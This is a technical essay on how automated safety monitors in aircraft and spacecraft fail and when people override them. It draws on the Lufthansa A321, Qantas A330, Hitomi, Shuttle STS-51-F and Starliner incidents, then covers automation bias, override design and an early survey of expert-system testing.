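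The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing with as much real equipment as possible and including trajectory data in the specifications. It also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates whatever happened. That would probably have saved this flight, because both units were healthy. But a unit that keeps transmitting can also send the computer bad data, which the receiving software must be able to detect.

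Comparing several sensors is the usual way to recognise bad data, but it fails if most of them are wrong. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao. An interim report by the German accident investigators, BFU (2015), describes what happened to its three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If the angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

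About eight minutes after take-off, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze, and the angle used by the system stayed at about 4.5°. The flight computers have a protection that lowers the nose when this angle exceeds a threshold, which falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises. By Mach 0.675 the threshold had fallen to 4.2°, 0.3° below the frozen readings. The protection activated as soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot was pulling back on the sidestick. The commander took over, pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

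As long as the computers accept sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two in their calculations, and both were frozen. The computers also compare all three sensors with their average and reject any that differs by too much. They rejected sensor 3, the correct one, about a minute after the descent began, so this rejection did not start the descent.

The comparison was bound to favour the frozen sensors. If two sensors are frozen at angle *F* and the third correctly reads *T*, the average is (2*F* + *T*)/3. The differences from that average are

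frozen sensors: |*F* − *T*|/3 each; correct sensor: 2|*F* − *T*|/3.

The correct sensor is always twice as far from the average, so it reaches the limit first wherever the designers set it.

The misdiagnosis also misled the technicians on the ground and the crew. A maintenance message named sensor 3, so the technicians suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no change, and switched it back on. The commander had to keep pulling the sidestick more than halfway back to hold altitude. After looking at the readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the second data unit almost an hour after the descent. With the third already rejected, this disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again and landed safely.

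Two sensors had frozen together before, on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in France in 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered sensors 1 and 2 when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and it froze at altitude. In that accident the frozen readings had the opposite effect and kept the protection from responding when the aircraft really did approach a stall.

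Sensors exposed to the same water and cold do not fail independently, even if each works perfectly on a test bench. BFU examined the Lufthansa sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), from the European aviation regulator EASA, found that certain makes of sensor were more susceptible to bad conditions than the latest design from another supplier.

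About a month after the incident, Airbus gave pilots an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three data units, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. EASA later required airlines to replace the susceptible sensors in positions 1 and 2. New software followed, including a version that the FAA, the American regulator, described in 2016 as better at detecting several blocked sensors at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required another version, L99, and gave airlines two or three years to install it, depending on the model. EASA let airlines drop the emergency procedure once an aircraft had suitable sensors and software.

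### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three data units began sending spikes, which are brief false values. The computers had a filter designed to handle a fault in a single unit, but two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The official account is *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

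The flight computers normally used the average of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2. ATSB describes three defences against a false reading:

- If any sensor differed from the median of the three by more than a set amount for over 1 second, the computers rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed by more than a set amount, the computers immediately stopped using both readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
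- In normal operation, the computers limited how fast the value could change.

At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers averaged the current readings once, without comparing the sensors or limiting the change, and then resumed normal operation. The designers wanted a fresh reading at this point because they considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old one during a sharp manoeuvre.

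Airbus used simulations to find a pattern of spikes that would reproduce the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. This is the pattern for the first dive, timed from the start of the first spike:

| Time | Sensor 1 | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | Correct, about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | First spike begins | 2.3°, from memory |
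| Before 1 s | First spike ends, so the computers don't reject the unit | 2.3°, from memory |
| By 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6°, has begun | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | Second spike still present | (50.6° + 2.3°)/2, or about 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | Second spike continues | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | Correct again | Falls gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26° would mean a stall, so the computers moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down. Stall protection contributed 4° of this, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed 6°. The pilots' controls had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The limit on the rate of change, which normally kept out false values, slowed the return to the correct value.

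A more obvious fault would have done no harm. If sensor 1 had stuck at 50.6°, the computers would have rejected its unit after 1 second, before they next took a reading. They also coped with single spikes and drifting readings. An engineer could inject all of these faults and see the filter work every time, because it failed only if a new spike was present when the memory period ended.

The chance that a memory period ends during a spike depends on how often the unit produces spikes. If spikes filled 1% of the time at random, about one memory period in 100 would end during one. Airbus knew before the design work that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any single flight. In 2008 the faulty unit produced them repeatedly, probably by attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. Its built-in tests could not detect this, so the unit sent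 the false angles as valid data.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory to fix an earlier problem. The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, originally used the algorithm from the smaller A320. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3, which are on the same side of the fuselage, were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1 although it was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them revealed that one faulty unit could make the new version fail.

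According to the safety assessment, false angles could cause a dive only if two data units were wrong at once. Airbus used failure analyses from the units' suppliers to calculate that this would happen less than once per billion flight hours. The supplier's analysis for this model didn't include repeated, undetected spikes. The regulator would not normally have looked closely at such a change, and generally saw only the final design. Airbus also said it could not practically test every combination of inputs.

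The estimate for two units can also be too low if one cause affects both. The Lufthansa aircraft whose sensors froze was a different type, but Airbus and EASA issued similar warnings for the A330 and A340.

Each flight computer also had a second channel that calculated the elevator position separately and compared it with the actual one. This channel detected a difference within about two seconds of the first dive, and another computer took over the elevators. But both channels used the same algorithm and the same false angles, so their results differed only because they took their readings at slightly different times. The resulting message indicated a pitch fault in the flight computer, though the original fault was in the data unit. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first, and Airbus needed at least four spikes and two memory periods to reproduce it.

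Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for handling a unit that failed this way, then redesigned the algorithm. According to ATSB (2011), false data from any one unit could not affect the new version. The supplier agreed to improve the unit's built-in tests, although nobody had established exactly what started the failure.

### An estimate that nothing corrected

In the Hitomi case, the sensors probably worked, and the false value came from the satellite's software. Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray observatory launched on 17 February 2016. It tracked its attitude with gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning, and a star tracker, which finds its direction from the positions of stars. Gyroscopes have small steady errors, so the software used the star tracker to estimate and subtract them.

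The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, describes how the Hitomi satellite began to rotate by mistake. Early on 26 March, the satellite turned towards a new target. Its estimate of the gyroscope error rose, as it had after earlier turns, but this time the star tracker didn't bring it back down, and it stayed at 21.7° per hour. As a result, the software calculated that the satellite was turning when it was still. The software tried to stop the rotation using the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning in the opposite direction, and this set the satellite rotating.

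JAXA's simulations confirmed that the star tracker's behaviour could leave the estimate too high. Spaceflight 101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* explains that the software was set to reject star tracker data to avoid occasional noise. Under such a rule, a wrong estimate can make the software reject the readings that would correct it. For example, if the software rejects any reading more than one degree from its estimate, an error of 21.7° per hour passes that limit in less than three minutes, after which the software rejects every correct reading as noise.

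A sun sensor could have provided an independent check, but the attitude software did not use it. The Register (2016) reports that the designers left it out because its field of view was only 20° and they feared false alarms. According to Spaceflight 101, they also decided against an automatic switch to safe mode if the software kept rejecting star tracker data for a long time. They wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions, so they left that decision to ground controllers.

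The controllers had little contact with the satellite. JAXA estimates that the satellite's attitude went wrong at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time. Data from ground stations in Spain and Australia showed the problem at 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52, in passes of about 13 minutes each. The satellite broke up at about 10:37, almost five hours after the first warning. Even with that much warning, a plan that relies on people has to allow for the time they need to notice a problem, agree on its cause and wait for the next pass.

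Meanwhile, the reaction wheels were accumulating momentum. Magnetic devices should have removed it, but they couldn't work properly with the satellite in the wrong attitude. The software correctly detected that the situation was critical and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thruster settings were wrong, so the thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels and other parts broke off.

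Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that ground controllers had changed those settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that altered its balance. The satellite received the new values 11 days after launch, so a test before launch could not have caught the mistake. The Register adds that the project had no documented plan for changing the settings, and that JAXA and the company that made the change did not share the technical details. The error did no visible harm for 27 days, until safe mode used the thrusters.

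Safe mode does not need a diagnosis of the fault, but it depends on correct information about the spacecraft, such as its mass and how its thrusters will turn it. Any change to those values calls for a new test of safe mode, at least in a simulator. JAXA gave up trying to recover Hitomi on 28 April and extended its investigation to the policies and processes behind the design.

### Runaway thrust and corrupted data

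In 2019 both engines of an All Nippon Airways Boeing 787 shut down after landing, and in 2021 the same thing happened to an airBaltic Airbus A220. In each case, a protection against runaway thrust activated although neither engine had run away. This protection exists because an engine stuck at high power can push an aircraft off the runway. It compares the engine's actual power with the power set with the pilot's lever, and cuts off the fuel if the engine is producing far too much.

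However, an engine takes time to slow down, so its power briefly exceeds the demand whenever a pilot pulls the lever back quickly. The protection has to distinguish this delay from a broken engine control, and has little time to do so on a runway. Giving each engine its own protection doesn't make a double shutdown much less likely, because pilots usually move both levers together and both engines use the same logic. Stopping both engines is mostly an inconvenience on the ground but could be fatal in the air, so the protection should no longer be able to do so after take-off.

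Corrupted data are a problem for any monitor, because its own memory can be corrupted too. In November 2025 Airbus asked airlines to update about 6,000 A320-family aircraft after analysing an incident on a JetBlue flight. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, the analysis found that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. From 30 November, EASA grounded any affected aircraft that had not been updated.

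The fault was in the elevator aileron computer, the same kind of computer that had received new software after the Lufthansa incident. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* identifies L104 as the version to remove and describes the danger as uncommanded elevator movements, possibly strong enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. ch-aviation describes L104 as the replacement, which seems to be a mistake.

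Airbus identified radiation as a possible cause, but this is hard to prove after the event because radiation may leave no damage. The ATSB similarly lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had caused the fault in the Qantas data unit, although it considered a software bug, electrical interference and several other triggers unlikely. It called high-energy particles a continuing risk for airborne equipment.

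If radiation changes a stored limit or an intermediate result, the computer may use the wrong value every time, so a three-strike counter is a weak defence. Engineers can inject such errors by altering memory while the software runs, but they have to choose which of millions of bits to change, and when.

### How often monitors prevent harm

These cases were all chosen because a monitor or protection went wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. They are also weak evidence about the benefits, because when a monitor works there is usually no accident to investigate, and sometimes nobody notices. On the A330, for example, the computers could reject a faulty data unit without warning the crew. Passengers would have felt nothing when the algorithm handled false angles correctly, which the ATSB found it could do in almost all situations.

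To decide whether a protection is worth having, an engineer needs to compare two quantities:

- harm prevented = rate of real dangers × share the protection stops × harm from each;
- harm caused = rate of false responses × harm from each.

Accident reports can help estimate how often monitors cause accidents. The Qantas flight was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Accident reports can't show how many accidents monitors prevent, because that requires an estimate of how many aircraft would have stalled without the protection. Airbus told the ATSB that modern aircraft with complex systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations, but engines, training and air traffic control have also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the monitors.

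Selection also makes a single event hard to interpret. Airbus had aimed for less than one false dive of this kind per billion hours. If the aircraft had just met that target, the chance of at least one in 28 million hours would have been only about 3%. But investigators examined this hazard because it had occurred. If an aircraft had 100 independent hazards that each just met the target, the chance of at least one occurring in the same period would be about 94%. The reconstruction of the spikes is therefore the strongest evidence of a flaw in the algorithm, because it shows how one faulty unit could defeat it.

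The ATSB judged the rate acceptable under the certification rules, which class this kind of dive as hazardous but not catastrophic. The data unit failure was also rare, with three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation. Only one of the three led to a dive, and one event is too few to estimate how often the filter would have failed.

A list of accidents alone would leave out many incidents that people stopped in time, which would make monitors look less dangerous than they are. On Shuttle mission STS-51-F, for example, controllers intervened after faulty sensors had shut down one engine. Leaving out the cases where monitors worked has the opposite effect, and the list doesn't show which bias is larger.

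Investigators can sometimes estimate how often a fault occurs by examining data from ordinary flights. After the Lufthansa incident, BFU collected analyses of airlines' flight data to see how often individual sensors had wrongly given a constant reading. The analyses included flights on which nothing had gone wrong, but the results were hard to combine because the airlines had used different methods and BFU did not know all the details.

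## Human override in incidents and simulator experiments

People with better information may be able to override a monitor whose response would do harm. They can block the response in advance, cancel it once it is under way, or bring back equipment that the software has switched off. During a Space Shuttle launch in 1985, controllers blocked a response after failed sensors had caused the shutdown of a healthy engine. In 2024, controllers brought back thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule. The thrusters really had lost power, but the spacecraft couldn't reach the space station without them.

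### A healthy engine shut down during launch

The Shuttle *Challenger* lifted off on 29 July 1985 on mission STS-51-F, with seven astronauts aboard. A turbine drove the fuel pump in each of its three main engines, and an engine could explode if its turbine overheated. Two sensors per engine, A and B, measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine. If the temperature passed a limit called the redline, the engine's computer shut the engine down.

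NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) describes two checks against false readings. The computer sampled each sensor once a second and needed three successive readings over the redline. It also ignored any reading too high to be real. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) gives this upper limit as 2,900 degrees Rankine, or about 2,440°F. The highest safe temperature was about 1,300°F, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*. The computer would therefore treat a failing sensor's readings as a real emergency if they fell in the range of more than 1,000°F between these two temperatures.

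| Time after lift-off | Event | Automatic shutdown of the remaining engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min 0 s | Engine 1, sensor A shows the first signs of failure, then drifts | On |
| 3 min 41 s | Engine 1, sensor B fails | On |
| 5 min 43 s | Engine 1, sensor A passes the redline and the computer shuts the engine down | The system inhibits it |
| About 7 min | *Challenger* could now reach Europe on one engine | The crew enables it |
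| 8 min 13 s | Engine 3, sensor B passes the redline | The crew inhibits it |
| 9 min 42 s | The remaining engines cut off as planned | No longer needed |

The computer detected that sensor B on engine 1 had failed and stopped using its readings. Whether the engine kept running then depended on sensor A, which was already failing. The three-reading rule did not protect against steady sensor drift.

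Other data showed that the pump was healthy. If the pump had been running hot, an oxidiser valve would have moved to supply it with more power, but the valve stayed where it was. The engine's discharge pressures were also normal.

*Challenger* reached a lower orbit than planned on its two remaining engines. The crew burned about 4,100 pounds of manoeuvring propellant to lighten the Shuttle, starting 23 seconds after the shutdown. If the engine had stopped a few seconds earlier, *Challenger* might have had to land in Spain.

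Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, now had to decide whether to turn automatic shutdown back on for the other two. The system had inhibited it after the first shutdown in case more sensors failed. About seven minutes into the flight, *Challenger* could cross the Atlantic on a single engine, so Howard had the crew re-enable automatic shutdown. Howard later explained that controllers didn't want to inhibit it unless they had to.

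About a minute later, *Challenger* passed the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its external fuel tank safely. Seconds after that, sensor B on engine 3 failed. Howard had now lost three of the six sensors, but the other engine readings looked good. Howard called "limits to inhibit", the flight director repeated it, and the astronaut who spoke to the crew radioed it to them. *Challenger* reached orbit and stayed there for eight days, a day longer than planned.

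It isn't certain that the call saved the mission. According to the newsletter article, the reading from the last sensor on engine 3 rose close to the redline, but according to the NASA mission report, published a month later, it stayed within its limits. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether that sensor would have shut the engine down. Howard couldn't have known either, but the second sensor on engine 1 had already shut that engine down.

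The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, had been investigating these sensors since November 1983. The heat used to join parts of each sensor during manufacture made its barely visible platinum wire brittle. Three sensors had malfunctioned on earlier launches, though never two at once. Because all the sensors were made the same way, a second sensor was a less reliable backup than it appeared. Rocketdyne had worked out a fix by spring 1984 and spent much of the following year testing it. The first improved sensors flew on the next mission, in August 1985.

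### Five thrusters switched off near the space station

Starliner lifted off on 5 June 2024 on its first crewed flight, carrying the NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the International Space Station the next day, its guidance software stopped using five of the small thrusters that steer it. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, explains that the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside the software's limits, though the thrusters hadn't broken outright.

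NASA released its investigation report in February 2026. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the five thrusters triggered "fail off FDIR" and that the spacecraft temporarily lost six-degree-of-freedom control, the ability to move along and turn about all three axes. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes further extracts. Starliner could no longer move forward, its control of pitch and yaw was degraded, and it could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

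Wilmore described the approach to Eric Berger of Ars Technica in 2025. According to *Newly revealed details on Boeing Starliner’s mission highlight systemic engineering challenges* (Buntz, 2025), two thrusters dropped out first, leaving Starliner one failure away from losing full control. The flight rules called for breaking off the approach at that point. Then a third and fourth dropped out. Wilmore, who was flying by hand, doubted that the spacecraft could get home either.

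Mission control waived the rule and told Wilmore to go "hands off" so it could reset the thrusters. According to Berger in Central Florida Public Media's *Starliner's remarkable journey and the human factors of NASA missions* (2025), the reset brought back two of the four failed thrusters, and another failed almost immediately. Wilmore told Berger that if this fifth thruster had failed before those two returned, the spacecraft would have been "dead in the water". Buntz mentions a second reset. If it also recovered two thrusters, the count agrees with the investigators' total of five lost and four recovered.

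The software had correctly detected a problem. According to the investigators, the most likely causes were oxidiser that partly vaporised on its way to the thrusters, and Teflon valve seals that swelled out of place and restricted the flow. The number of firings requested by the guidance system also contributed. Buntz reports that engineers partly blamed repeated firing under manual control, but the investigators later found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns.

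Controllers did not override the software's decision to turn off the fifth thruster, and NASA left it off for the rest of the flight. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said the thruster had produced almost no thrust, SpaceNews reported at the time.

The investigators endorsed the decision to recover the thrusters and dock. Backing away to try again, or returning to Earth immediately, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. NASA still classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because the spacecraft had lost manoeuvrability so close to the station. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes NASA head Jared Isaacman as saying the outcome "could have been very different" if the thrusters had not recovered.

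Returning the thrusters to service did not repair them. In July 2024, engineers fired a new thruster on the ground more than 1,000 times to simulate the trip to the station, then ran it through five simulated returns. After longer and more frequent pulses, they reproduced the loss of thrust. One aim, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024), was to learn how returning the thrusters to service might affect the rest of the flight, which the controllers had needed to know in June. NASA brought Starliner home empty, and Wilmore and Williams returned in another spacecraft in March 2025.

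Boeing has since added heat barriers and changed the software so the thrusters pulse less often. Emily B reports that the new design ran about 100°F cooler in ground tests. An uncrewed flight should test it in January 2027, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028.

### When an override does less harm

On the Shuttle, Howard chose opposite settings for the same switch about a minute apart. A small calculation shows why both could be right. Let *p* be the chance that the equipment really is failing, *F* the harm if failing equipment keeps running, and *S* the harm from shutting it down. If the monitor acts, the harm is *S* whether or not the alarm is true. If someone inhibits the monitor, the expected harm is *pF*. Inhibiting is therefore the better choice when

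*p* < *S*/*F*.

Suppose that an engine explosion counts as 100 units of harm. At seven minutes, losing an engine meant an emergency landing in Europe. If that counts as 1 unit, the crew should inhibit the shutdown only if the chance of a real fault is below 1%. At 8 minutes 13 seconds, losing an engine could have cost the Shuttle. If that counts as 80 units, the crew should inhibit the shutdown even if a real fault is more likely than not.

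The engine's computer could measure temperature, but it took no account of where the Shuttle was or the consequences of losing another engine. A designer could account for these factors by making a monitor's authority depend on the phase of flight. This would make the monitor harder to test, because each phase would need its own fault scenarios.

Independent data changes *p*. Say that one redline alarm in ten is real, that a hot pump would leave the valve and pressures looking normal only 1% of the time, and that a failed sensor would leave them normal 95% of the time. If they look normal, the chance that the alarm is real falls to

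(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%.

These figures are invented, but they show how much a second kind of measurement can add.

On Starliner, *p* was close to 1 because the thrusters had degraded, so the decision depended on whether using weak thrusters would do more harm than doing without them. A weak thruster can push the spacecraft less than the guidance system expects, and firing it again may heat it further. Switching off one weak thruster is sensible when plenty of others remain. But after several had been switched off, Starliner could not dock unless some were turned back on.

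A limit on chamber pressure is the same for the fifth thruster as for the first, although losing the fifth does far more damage. The Shuttle's designers had partly allowed for this by making the system stop shutting down engines automatically after the first. A similar rule for thrusters could keep weak ones in reserve, or require the crew's consent before the system removes another. It would have to exempt any thruster stuck firing, because that can send a spacecraft into a spin.

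### Trusting the software too much or too little

In both cases people questioned what the software had done, but psychologists have found that people often don't. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how airline pilots used automated aids in flight simulators, and described a tendency called automation bias. It led pilots in their experiments to make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated instruction even though other instruments contradict it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation has not reported it.

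Howard would have made an error of commission by accepting a false redline on engine 3 even though the pressures were normal. An operator who ignored a steady loss of thrust because no alarm had sounded would make an error of omission. Experts can make either kind of error. After two sensors froze on Lufthansa flight 1829, technicians on the ground first suggested switching off the working sensor's data unit, because that unit was listed in a maintenance message.

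Relying on a good monitor is usually reasonable, but it gives operators very little practice at disagreeing with it. If one alarm in 1,000 is wrong and an operator sees 50 alarms a year, the operator will see a wrong one about once every 20 years. Checking each alarm against other instruments takes effort and almost never changes the conclusion. When an alarm is wrong, the operator may have only seconds to disagree with it.

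Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect, making people respond more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. If only 1% of a monitor's alarms are real, an operator who ignores all of them will be right 99% of the time but will miss every fault the monitor detects. Telling operators to take every alarm seriously doesn't change how often the alarms they see are false.

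The two tendencies call for different tests. Experiments with a reliable monitor need to test whether people notice the rare wrong diagnosis. If the monitor often raises false alarms, it is more urgent to test whether people still act on a real fault after a long run of them. A short simulator session can easily miss a failure to respond, because participants arrive fresh and expect something to happen.

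The display can help in either case. If it shows only "turbine overheating", the operator is likely to just accept or reject the message. If it shows that either the turbine is overheating or its sensor has failed, along with the valve position and pressures, the operator knows what to check. Model-based programs such as Livingstone 2 can list possible causes in this way, but a list of six may be no use to an operator who has three seconds to decide.

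### Designing the switch

For an override to work, a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a command to the machine before the monitor acts or the damage occurs:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send and carry out the command < time available.

On engine 3, the time available could have been about three seconds, because once the computer had rejected sensor B, three high readings in a row from sensor A would have shut the engine down. Howard's instruction had to pass through two other people on the ground before an astronaut could carry it out. The call worked because Howard made it when the first sensor failed. If Howard had waited for sensor A to pass the redline, it would probably have come too late.

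When even that is too slow, someone has to make the decision beforehand. The Shuttle's designers did this, with time to think, when they built in the automatic inhibit after the first shutdown. Starliner's controllers had longer to decide because they could delay docking while they worked on the thrusters, but they still had to persuade themselves to waive a flight rule while more thrusters were dropping out.

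The operator also needs measurements that the suspect sensor cannot affect. An operator who sees only the monitor's diagnosis can block it but has little basis for judging whether it is right. Starliner's investigators recommended higher telemetry rates so that engineers could detect and resolve anomalies more easily, and Boeing is upgrading the flight recorder to record faster. Thrusters fire in short pulses, so slow sampling can miss much of what happens during each one.

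Designers also have to decide how much one switch should turn off. The inhibit on *Challenger* covered both remaining engines, although the sensors on engine 2 had not failed. For the last minute and a half of powered flight, neither engine would have shut down automatically if its turbine had actually overheated. A separate inhibit for engine 3 would have kept the protection on engine 2, but it would also have given the crew one more setting to get right under pressure. A false shutdown of engine 2 would have been just as damaging as one of engine 3, so a single switch has some advantages when one cause could make all the sensors fail.

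Planned overrides avoid most of the time pressure, but someone has to remember to end them. For example, the operators of Earth Observing One had to switch its sunlight monitor back on after each manoeuvre that pointed the open instruments towards the Sun from inside the Earth's shadow. Once the satellite returned to sunlight, the same attitude could damage the instruments.

Suppose that such a manoeuvre takes 10 minutes, and that once in 1,000 manoeuvres the operators forget to switch the monitor back on and don't notice for 30 days. The forgotten inhibits then add an average of 43 minutes without protection per manoeuvre, over four times the planned 10 minutes. Shortening the manoeuvres would do little to reduce the risk, because most of it comes from the forgotten inhibits.

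With a timer, nobody has to remember to re-arm the monitor. But if the manoeuvre starts late, the monitor may come back on while the instruments still point towards the hidden Sun, and trigger an unwanted response. If the timer is set too long, the satellite may enter sunlight unprotected. It would be safer to tie re-arming to the event that makes the protection necessary, here the satellite's exit from shadow, with a timer as a backup. The control room should also display every active inhibit, who set it and when it will end.

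Automatically re-arming the Shuttle's shutdown logic could have been dangerous. If a timer had restored the logic 30 seconds after Howard's call, the Shuttle would still have needed both engines, and the faulty sensor would still have been connected. An emergency inhibit may have to last until a person ends it or the danger has passed.

Restoring equipment also needs limits, because a reset clears the software's record that a unit has failed. If the cause is still present, the unit may fail again with worse results. Controllers can reset one thruster at a time and test-fire it briefly to check it before they depend on it. Designers can also cap the number of resets, though a cap of one per approach might have left Starliner without enough thrusters to dock.

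### Testing the people as well as the switch

The mechanics of an override are fairly easy to test. Engineers can send the inhibit command, inject a fault, and confirm that the monitor does not respond while other monitors still work. They can then re-arm it and inject the fault again. They should repeat the test with the processor overloaded and the radio link interrupted, since an override is most likely to matter when other things are going wrong. They should test a reset on equipment that has actually degraded, such as an overheated thruster, because resetting a healthy unit does not show how a damaged one will behave.

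Testing whether people will use the override correctly is harder. A simulator trial needs cases where the monitor is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because an operator who overrides everything would score perfectly on the wrong ones. The share of each also matters. The table shows how a crew that blocks 95% of a monitor's wrong responses, and mistakenly blocks 5% of its correct ones, would handle 1,000 responses from each of two monitors.

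| Monitor | Wrong responses | Wrong responses blocked | Correct responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wrong | 900 | 855 | 5 |
| Usually right | 10 | About 10 | About 50 |

The crew's power to override is plainly worth having with the first monitor, but with the second, the same crew blocks five correct responses for every wrong one. Overriding could still be worthwhile if wrong responses do much more harm than missing ones, but it might well be better to remove the override. Simulator results, like those from fault injection, need to be recalculated for the rates expected in service.

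Trials with people also can't be as large as trials with software. By the rule of three, showing that a crew wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of correct responses would take about 300 correct responses with none blocked. A program can run that many cases overnight, but a crew would take weeks, get tired and soon learn to expect false alarms. The first surprise is the most realistic, and it can't be repeated with the same crew. Experimenters can use more crews and spread the faults among ordinary tasks, but this makes the trials more expensive.

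Rehearsal in a simulator is valuable even when it provides little statistical evidence. Three days before *Challenger*'s launch, the same team had practised losing the centre engine and continuing to orbit. Brian Perry, the controller who chose the abort, said the real event "seemed real familiar". Because the team had just practised a very similar emergency, it would be risky to assume that a team that had last practised it a year before, or had never practised it, would perform as well.

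Starliner's crew and controllers were also unusually well prepared. Wilmore had flown the Shuttle, and a full team in Houston was watching the approach. A single operator on a night shift at a chemical plant may have the same authority to inhibit a monitor, with less training and nobody to consult. If designers rely on human override to make a monitor acceptable, they should test the override with the people who will be on duty.

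Two successful rescues would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample. If people overrode monitors successfully only 22% of the time, two attempts would still both succeed about 5% of the time. These two also aren't a random sample, because dramatic rescues attract reporters and investigators, while an override that turned out to be unnecessary may be recorded only in a log.

People have also overridden protection systems that were working correctly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the emergency cooling system started automatically. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow of water, and part of the core melted. They were trained and licensed, and were trying to prevent a different problem that their training had taught them to fear.

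## Surveys of practice and the rules for approval

A survey of sixty expert-system projects by researchers at IBM and NASA found that, around 1990, many of the systems that advised engineers and flight controllers had no written description of what they were supposed to do. The researchers conducted the survey in preparation for Space Station Freedom, which NASA later redesigned as the International Space Station.

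### What developers reported

Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, report survey answers from 70 people, some of whom they also interviewed. The questions covered requirements, development methods, accuracy, testing and the problems developers had. About three quarters of the programs diagnosed faults, mostly in aerospace, and 70% were in operation. The average program had taken 23 person-months to develop.

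| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No documented requirements | 52% |
| Tested the program's functions | 66% |
| Had the expert check the rules | 59% |
| Tested the program's structure | 44% |
| Had trouble working out how much the tests covered | 63% |
| Had trouble validating the knowledge itself | 60% |
| Had trouble with the complexity of the problem | 40% |
| Had trouble analysing real-time performance | 33% |

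Functional tests check a program's answers against what it should do, while structural tests try to exercise every part of it. The 44% for structural testing surprised the researchers, but interviews showed that many developers had tried to cover all the rules without ever measuring which ones had run. They also tested each rule as if it were independent of the others. Errors like those in the astronaut backpack program appear only when rules interact, and a program with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs.

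Most respondents had expected their program to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but about three quarters said it was less accurate than expected. Yet 96% of those with an opinion thought it at least as reliable as conventional software. A program can run for months without crashing and still give poor diagnoses. However, 93% of the respondents were developers judging their own work, often without written requirements. Every user rated verification and validation as hard, but there were only about five users.

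Kelley and colleagues recommended written requirements for checking expert systems, a standard development process, and work on developers' most common problems. They also wanted rules that were easier to read and divide into modules, better version control, and a way to classify programs by intended use. Some of the problems had little to do with expert systems themselves. The projects were small, and several developers knew their subject well but had little programming experience.

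The researchers then compared practice with the station's software requirements. They reduced 93 requirements to 50 distinct ones, of which 34 could apply to expert systems without much difficulty. Of the other 16, four were written for projects that finished each stage before starting the next, and five relied on detailed system requirements that expert-system developers seldom wrote. The last seven were harder to fix. For example, nobody had a clear way to divide an expert system's rules into modules or predict how long they would take to run. Independent checking was also difficult when the only person who could judge the rules was the expert who had supplied them.

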